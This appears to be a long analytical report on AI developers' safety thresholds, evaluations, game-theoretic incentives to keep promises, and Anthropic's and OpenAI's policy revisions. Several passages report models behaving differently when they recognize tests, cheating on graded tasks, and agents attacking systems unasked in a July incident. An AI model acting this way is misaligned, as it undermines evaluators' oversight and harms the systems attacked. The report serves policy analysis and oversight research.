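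Elicitation was also a problem in this study, where the participants did it themselves. They had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since more practiced users or better software might get better results from the same models. The study used models from mid-2025, and developers had moved on to newer ones by the time the results came out in February 2026.

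The trial does show that benchmarks alone can be misleading. Leading models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, yet they gave these beginners little measurable help in finishing the work. A threshold based on the written tests would have counted the models as dangerous on much weaker evidence. It may still be sensible to raise an alarm at that threshold, because a written test takes far less time than an eight-week trial.

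### Tests that wear out

Tests that are cheap to run soon become saturated, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. The developer then cannot use them to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

In early 2026, *wunan's shortform* quoted a discussion of one of Anthropic's system cards. The discussion noted that all of the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The card also reported a staff survey in which heavy users' median estimate of their own productivity gain was a factor of two. A survey can't saturate, but it can be weak evidence for other reasons. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought that its survey of model use provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, because of how the questions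 were framed, and because it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Models can also recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic looks for it by examining a model's internal activity during automated audits of its behavior. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found signs in 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the results, or in which direction.

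A small experiment suggests that models can behave very differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 percent against 53). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

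Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models. But its absolute figures were off, and a capability threshold depends on the absolute figure.

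These studies mostly concern how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do. Evaluation awareness would matter most for thresholds if a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous ability. None of these studies shows a model doing that. However, in work listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the environment looks fake. A model would use this kind of recognition to tell when to hide an ability. Cheating, by contrast, inflates capability scores, because a model that exploits a flaw in the grading gets credit for a task it hasn't done.

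A developer can make its tests more realistic, but OpenAI notes that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. In the earlier example, evaluation awareness would add an unknown number of points to the error, and using 2,400 tasks instead of 200 would not change that number.

### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rest on a single test. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds:

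- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic compares this rate with two baselines: the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and the fastest progress it has seen without such a contribution over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

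Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase, so doubling the rate means reaching 81-fold in one year. Doubling the yearly figure instead would give 18-fold and set the threshold far too low.

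The policy also distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling progress. If researchers write code twice as fast but still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments, the results won't arrive twice as fast. Recent figures for productivity and progress differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

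The 95 percent interval for METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it includes the doubling that would count as dramatic acceleration. The choice of measure adds to the doubt. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in only three of the four capability measures it examined.

The baseline is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Zinner recounts that Anthropic, in its August risk report, was fairly confident that a speedup in 2025 came mostly from causes other than AI. If that is right, the baseline may need to include the faster pace of 2025, and doubling it would be harder. If AI caused much of the speedup, the baseline should be slower and the threshold is easier to reach.

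More access doesn't remove these difficulties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's wording requires the company to determine that a doubling has occurred or is coming, but the link to automation need only be plausible. Including expected progress lets the company act before the acceleration shows up in finished models, which is valuable because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. But outsiders can't check a forecast by rerunning it, as they can with a benchmark.

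Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold, which it revised in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement. The company admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

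### Fixed numbers and written arguments

These difficulties help explain why Anthropic has moved away from fixed numbers. Its first policy called for evaluations specified in advance and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, but the company dropped both in October 2024. The Board was supposed to approve the tests beforehand, but the company's most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Anthropic also thought that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

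The 2024 policy replaced the numbers with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This was less precise but in one respect stricter, because it put the burden of proof on the developer. Version 3.4 extends the approach to safeguards. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet be highly specific about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be needed. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models.

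Relying on an argument instead of a fixed threshold has considerable advantages. Assessors can combine results from a saturated benchmark, a small laboratory trial and a survey, and explain how much weight each deserves. They can also respond to a danger that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. Fixed thresholds, moreover, can be set in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy set one for models able to replicate and adapt on their own. The company later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing.

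But that episode also shows why critics want fixed numbers. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting a mistaken threshold or moving an inconvenient one, and written arguments make it even harder to tell. In the bargaining experiments, extra material made people more biased, and a long safety argument contains a great deal of material. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, observing that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but until someone has that power, each company judges its own argument.

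Numerical thresholds limit how much a developer can adjust after seeing the results, though they would not have made the biology trial conclusive or fixed the baseline for AI progress. That limit seems worth keeping, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the right tests years ahead. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They changed some criteria along the way, and lowered the standard for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level after the study had ended. But they were still blind to the groups, so they couldn't have chosen that change to favor one of them. Readers can also see which analysis came later and discount it accordingly.

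A few weeks before it tests a model, a developer could write down the tasks, the effort it will put into elicitation, its allowance for capabilities that this effort will miss, and the score below which it considers the threshold ruled out. A model that scored below that level could go ahead. For any other model, the developer would have to make a written case to someone who can reject it. The developer would still need judgement to set the allowance, but it would have to set it before it knew which figure would let the model through.

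## Will a developer keep its promise if its rivals make none?

Suppose a developer writes down its tests in advance, runs them honestly and finds that its model has crossed the threshold. It has promised to delay the launch until stronger safeguards are ready, but a rival with a similar model is about to launch without them. Whether the developer keeps its promise depends on how much it would lose by waiting, what happens if it breaks its word, and whether its choice affects the rival's.

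### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Developers A and B have each promised a six-week delay, and each can keep or break that promise. Delaying costs a developer $40 million in postponed sales. If only one delays, it also loses customers worth $30 million to the other. Launching without safeguards risks an accident or an attack. Because the public would blame the whole industry, every such launch costs each developer an expected $25 million in lost trust and tighter regulation.

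The table shows what each developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

| | B honors | B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| **A honors** | A: −40, B: −40 | A: −95, B: +5 |
| **A abandons** | A: +5, B: −95 | A: −50, B: −50 |

If A expects B to honor the promise, A loses $40 million by doing the same and gains $5 million by launching. If A expects B to launch, A loses $95 million by waiting and $50 million by launching too. Either way, launching leaves A $45 million better off. B is in the same position, so both launch and lose $50 million each. If both had waited, each would have lost only $40 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

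The $45 million is the $40 million cost of the delay plus the $30 million in customers, minus the $25 million that A expects to lose from its own unsafe launch. If A expected to lose more than $70 million from that launch, it would wait even without a promise. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the public, which the table doesn't include.

### When honoring the promise pays

Schelling's house buyer made his promise believable by agreeing to forfeit more than he could gain by breaking it. A developer that breaks its promise might be fined, lose a government contract or lose its best researchers, but only if someone finds out. Everyone would notice if it openly launched early, but a hidden test result or safeguards that don't work may go undetected.

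If the penalty is $100 million and the chance of being caught is 30 percent, the expected penalty is $30 million. That is less than $45 million, so A still launches. A does better by honoring its promise once the penalty rises above $150 million or the chance of being caught rises above 45 percent. Outside checks increase the chance of being caught, but they achieve little if the penalty is small.

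The rival's response matters as well. A delay by B is worth $55 million to A, because it is worth $30 million in customers and avoids the $25 million that B's unsafe launch would cost A. If A's decision to wait makes B more likely to wait, A can count part of that $55 million as a benefit of keeping its promise. Honoring therefore pays when

p × F + r × (s + h) > c + s − h

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty, and r is how much A's waiting raises the probability that B waits. The cost of the delay is c, the value of the customers who switch is s, and h is what each unsafe launch costs each developer.

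With an expected penalty of $30 million, A should wait if doing so raises the chance that B waits by more than 27 percentage points. With no penalty, the increase would have to be more than 82 points. A's decision depends on how much its waiting raises that chance, not on how high the chance is. If B is 90 percent likely to wait whatever A does, A has no extra reason to wait.

B might not respond, though, because it gains $45 million by launching once A has delayed. B also needs a reason to delay, and future models could provide one. Suppose each developer delays for as long as the other does, and never again after a breach. Breaking the promise then brings in $45 million once but costs $10 million on every later model, because the developer loses $50 million instead of $40 million. Keeping the arrangement is worthwhile only if both expect it to cover at least five more models.

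A developer may not expect five more rounds if it thinks its next model will automate research and so give it a lasting lead. The prospect of future cooperation therefore does the least to keep developers to their promises at the automated-research threshold, where the temptation to go ahead may be greatest.

### More competitors, and what they know about each other

Reciprocity is harder to rely on when there are more developers. If each rival has a 90 percent chance of matching a delay, independently of the others, a developer with one rival can be fairly confident that the rival will match its delay. With five rivals, the chance that all of them match it is only 59 percent, so a promise that applies only if every rival does so will often not apply.

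A developer may also not know how close its rivals are. If A is ten weeks ahead of B, it can wait six weeks without losing any customers. Launching early is then worth only $15 million, and the expected penalty of $30 million is enough to stop it. If A is two weeks ahead, launching early is worth the full $45 million, and the expected penalty is not enough to stop it.

Now suppose A can't tell which of these is true. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it has a long lead, launching early is worth $35 million on average, so A launches, even if it is far ahead and would have waited had it known. If A puts the chance at two in three, the average falls to $25 million and A waits, even if B is right behind and A would have launched had it known. So information about rivals' progress can make a developer more or less careful, depending on what it believed before.

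### Promising alone, conditionally or together

A unilateral promise is simple, and outsiders can check it without investigating the rest of the industry. But it exposes the developer to the worst result in the table, a loss of $95 million. The promise will usually hold only if the penalty is large or the delay is short enough to cost little.

A conditional promise to delay if the rival does avoids that result and gives the rival a reason to cooperate. It can fail if each developer waits for the other to go first, or if they can't see what the other is doing. Suppose B intends to copy A but judges A's safeguards correctly only 80 percent of the time. A's delay then raises the chance that B delays from 20 to 80 percent, which is worth $33 million to A. Together with the expected penalty of $30 million, this is enough to make A delay. Without the penalty, B would have to be right about 91 percent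 of the time. Outside verification therefore helps both by making cheating riskier and by letting honest developers recognize each other.

A collective agreement would bind both developers and have someone else enforce it. If an inspector raised the chance of being caught to 60 percent, the expected penalty would be $60 million and both developers would wait, whatever they believed about each other. Each would lose $40 million instead of $50 million, so each would benefit from an agreement that exposes it to a penalty. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for rules that bind the whole industry while refusing to follow them alone. (Asking is also cheap when the rules are unlikely to pass, so the request by itself proves little.)

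### Anthropic's old promise

Anthropic's promise is now openly conditional. GovAI points out that its policy before February 2026 already had an exception for the behavior of others, but many people understood that policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary.

Under the first version, from 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. The commitments were therefore conditional in principle from the start, but GovAI faults Anthropic for giving the impression that the promise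 was binding and failing to correct it.

By early 2026, it had become difficult to rule out that a model had passed one of the thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Passing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had mitigated the risks from models pursuing goals that nobody intended. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed, but admitted that confidence was increasingly hard to achieve and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

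### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The distinction is clearest for the automated-research threshold. Anthropic recommends that a developer with a model that crosses this threshold make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

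Anthropic's own plans for that threshold are more modest than the standard it recommended, which it didn't promise to meet. It plans to fund ambitious research on security, keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, test its models' behavior and publish risk reports. RAND Security Level 4, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level attackers, also became a recommendation for the industry, while Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

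Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

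The game shows only that waiting alone is bad for the developer, but Anthropic claims it could be bad for everyone. Suppose each launch without safeguards exposes the public to $1 billion of expected harm. If A waits and B launches, the public faces $1 billion of expected harm instead of the $2 billion it would face if both launched. For A's delay to make the world less safe, A's loss of influence would have to cause more than $1 billion of harm later. That is possible if the delay is long enough to put A out of the race and A is the more careful developer, but it is much less plausible for a six-week delay. Any developer can also persuade itself that it is the more careful one.

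Another reason for the rewrite, GovAI reports, is that the old promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem with any strict rule that a developer applies to itself. The February 10 decision doesn't show that Anthropic acted on the incentive, but it shows how much could depend on a judgement that the company found difficult to make. Someone else could have made that judgement, which would have given Anthropic less reason to weaken the consequence of crossing a threshold.

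### Karnofsky's defense and GovAI's verdict

Karnofsky led the development of the new version. According to GovAI, he acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. He described how much effort the existing protections had taken and claimed that the highest levels of security, such as RAND Security Level 5, aren't currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. If he is right about both, the old policy could have committed Anthropic to a pause with no clear end. In the game, Anthropic's loss from the delay would then have no upper limit, and no realistic penalty would be large enough to make the company keep its promise.

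GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, but it became more positive after a closer look. It considered three options for Anthropic. The company could keep its promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could formally keep the promise but use the exception in the footnote, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could withdraw the promise openly, explain why and publish more about its risks. GovAI preferred the last option because it considered honesty about constraints better than a commitment that a company won't follow.

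The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why the company decided to proceed. GovAI knew of no other developer that did this in a structured way. The accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic can change and says are not hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of them, and it met the goal for finding jailbreaks in its own classifiers about three months early. Goals like these burden a developer much less than a halt would, so it has less reason to abandon them when rivals do nothing. But Anthropic itself chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them.

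GovAI still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, launching without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. If Anthropic now admits to unacceptable risk in a risk report and justifies the launch there, it would not face the same reaction. In the game's terms, Anthropic reduced its own penalty. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing anything more in return.

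The better objection to the rewrite seems to be that Anthropic could have replaced an open-ended pause with something limited, such as a fixed delay after a model crosses a threshold, even if it was right to drop a promise it wouldn't keep. GovAI suggested other commitments that would not depend on rivals, including minimum staffing for the safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level. Either would have been fairly easy to keep and easy for an outsider to check.

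GovAI also argued that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported on an essay in which Amodei called for government to have the power to block dangerous AI.

### What the competitor clauses require

A competitor clause makes a developer's obligations depend on what other developers do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has three such clauses. Two can require the company to delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

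The first applies when Anthropic is in the lead. If it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is the case in the game where A is ten weeks ahead and would lose no customers by delaying.

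Another clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the models are safe. Anthropic will then reduce overall risk at least as much as those competitors do, and delay until it can. Delay is less likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage in this case because its competitors are also being careful.

The remaining clause applies to models in general. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. GovAI welcomed this as support for a "race to the top", in which good practices spread between companies.

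None of these clauses requires a delay in the most worrying case, where a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies, and will have to use its judgement. Both of the clauses that can force a delay require strong or clear evidence, so Anthropic may proceed if the evidence is mixed. The burden of proof has moved to whoever wants a delay. Under the 2024 footnote, the stricter safeguards were the starting point, and a rival's behavior could justify lowering them. As GovAI observes, Anthropic now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

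The second clause is also hard to trigger because it requires evidence about *all* competitors with such models. A single reckless company would release Anthropic from the duty to match the careful ones. With five serious rivals, each 90 percent likely to be careful, the clause would fail to apply about 41 percent of the time, even if Anthropic had perfect information.

### Justifying a launch by comparison with rivals

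The policy also allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little danger to the risks other companies' models already pose, an approach called marginal risk analysis. Each company's analysis can be accurate and still lead to a bad result. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, and five create a 12 percent chance. Any one of the five developers can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point. If all five reason this way, none withdraws its model and the risk stays at 12 percent.

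Anthropic has put some limits on justifying its decisions by comparison with rivals. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, however small its share of the total risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses the comparison to help justify proceeding, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its rivals', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. These steps make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse without saying so, although both bodies that must approve are part of its own governance.

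### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, the company stated more clearly that it could pause even when the competitor clauses didn't require it. This adds no obligation, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to claim later that its policy prevented a pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

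Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but the model has to do more to meet the threshold. It must be able to substitute for the scarce experts whose skill is the main barrier to such weapons.

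Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it redacts part of a public risk report, which the company says its previous report already did. Anthropic also stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all employees with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 people, citing the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. The change reduces the number of insiders who could notice a misleading report.

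Anthropic's changelog lists no change to what the competitor clauses require. But the April and July revisions of the automated-research threshold affected those clauses indirectly, because the threshold determines which models count as highly capable. Under the July revision, for example, neither of the clauses that can force a delay would apply merely because AI had sped up research, if overall progress stayed constant.

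These definitions became important in November 2026, when Anthropic declared in a securities filing that the automated-research threshold had been met. The competitor clauses should now matter for the first time, but neither of the strict ones seems to apply. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to build its successors across the industry. If so, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same point. He also described a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets without being asked to, which makes it difficult to claim strong evidence that every competitor can show its risks are contained. Based on Amodei's account of the industry, Anthropic appears to be in the gap between the two clauses, where it may proceed.

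Other critics objected to Anthropic being in the race at all. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. The institute was behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

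In his September essay, Amodei tried to change the situation that Anthropic had cited in February. In 2023 he had thought that slowing down made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he had changed his mind, both because AI's growing role in building AI had driven rapid progress since the summer and because of the incident with OpenAI's agents. That incident had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

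Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would host embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify its commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research.

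Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step also makes the others easier, because rivals can't respond to a delay they can't confirm. The second step needs outside help. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would require government support. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products, whatever its purpose, closely resembles the deals that competition law exists to prevent.

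The early responses were encouraging on the requests that were easiest to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI made the same commitment on embedded evaluators, although he thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei also welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline lets governments exchange information after an incident, but it doesn't commit either of them to a slower pace.

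Amodei attributes this kind of imitation to a race to the top. When people accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. After a few of these conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game, a developer would then lose less by keeping a promise, because its care would win staff and customers as well as lose sales. Rivals would also be more likely to follow.

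The evidence for a race to the top is mostly Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Embedded evaluators are also a much smaller burden than a long delay, so OpenAI's response to one is weak evidence of how it would respond to the other. Setting an example also has a drawback. Amodei concedes that a race to the top works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic thereby encourages two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and that even the industry's best practices are still badly inadequate.

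By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) summarizes his argument that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, because a single one that fails to comply could endanger the public. One of his five principles would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next generation, except for safety work. Anthropic announced its own voluntary waiting period of 14 days at the same time.

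The difference between those figures matches the game's prediction, since Anthropic is prepared to accept a delay four to six times as long if its rivals have to accept it too. But the 14-day delay, the later start of training and the halt to general releases also weaken the argument it made in February. The company slowed down without first getting every rival to promise the same, so it could evidently tolerate limited delays. The measures are still easy to reverse, and Diario TI reports that Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

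Amodei continues to reject a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. The answer matters because only the concern about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do. A reliably verified agreement that bound everyone could remove that concern, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the benefits are worth the risk even when no one is racing.

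## What have developers done when a threshold was reached?

Since the spring of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each announced that a model had reached one of their thresholds, or that they could no longer rule it out. They usually added safeguards and then released the model. The table lists the main cases, including one in which Anthropic decided that a model suspected of reaching a threshold had not reached it.

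| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | What the framework required | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early warning for cyberattacks | A response plan | Tested more often, sped up work on safeguards, kept the model available |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Known chemical and biological weapons (not ruled out) | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | Added both and released the model |
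| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | "High" in biology and chemistry (as a precaution) | Adequate safeguards before release, security controls during development | Added safeguards and released the model |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | "High" in cybersecurity (as a precaution) | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehavior, according to critics | Released the model and disputed the critics' reading |
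| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating an entry-level researcher (suspected) | A written case on the risks from misaligned goals | Ruled that the model had not crossed, but published a sabotage report |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Safeguards during development and before release | Delayed parts of the work, then released the model with limits on its cyber abilities |
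| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, future models | Automated research (declared on a forecast) | Delay only if a competitor clause applied | Paused general releases of new advanced models later that month |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | "High" in AI self-improvement | Adequate safeguards before release, security controls during development | Added monitoring and released the model |

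OpenAI's "High" ratings soon became routine. By mid-2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as "High" in both cybersecurity and biology.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biological thresholds

Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4 came partly from a small trial described in the model's system card. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those who had the model without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this too close to its threshold to rule out that the model had crossed it, so it applied the ASL-3 protections. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without them on the same day.

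This is roughly how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But eight days earlier, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, the half of the protections that guards the model's weights. Before then, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an unusually capable employee working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who decided to steal the weights for personal reasons.

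Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, criticized the company for weakening the requirement just before it took effect. Insiders are very hard to defend against, and it was probably better for Anthropic to narrow the promise than to break it. But the timing is a problem, because Anthropic had published the policy seven months earlier and could have narrowed the standard at any point since. By waiting until the week before launch, it made the promise fit the safeguards it had, and no outsider had established whether those safeguards met the original standard.

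OpenAI reached its own biological threshold two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for a user. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the "High" safeguards as a precaution. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether the answers were dangerous. OpenAI could also ban users who kept asking for dangerous material.

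Both companies therefore put the burden of proof on themselves, although a positive finding would have been bad for business. However, neither company had to cancel a product, and the classifiers affected only a small share of customers. These cases are good evidence that developers will add safeguards when a threshold requires them, but weak evidence that they would accept a long delay.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

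In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby a California law that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

The dispute was about which safeguards the "High" rating required. A model with strong hacking skills might help a criminal, but it could also do damage on its own, such as by deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against both dangers and that OpenAI had addressed only misuse.

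OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to Fortune's report on the complaint, the company read it as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined "High" cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its internal safety advisers agreed. But OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

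OpenAI may have intended this reading when it wrote the framework. But it published the reading alongside the model, when the other reading would have meant more work or a later launch. OpenAI could easily have clarified the sentence months earlier, before anyone knew which model would depend on it. The company also decided both what the rule meant and whether the model satisfied it. Its framework gave no outsider the role that the evaluator had in the launch-week example.

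The disputed safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex were meant to address the kind of harm that occurred in July, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems although no user had asked them to. The safeguards would not necessarily have prevented this intrusion, because the agents ran on different models and it happened during internal testing.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

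OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and confirmed the rating on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

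Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) that nobody had given it. Working with experts, it also took control of a computer through a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

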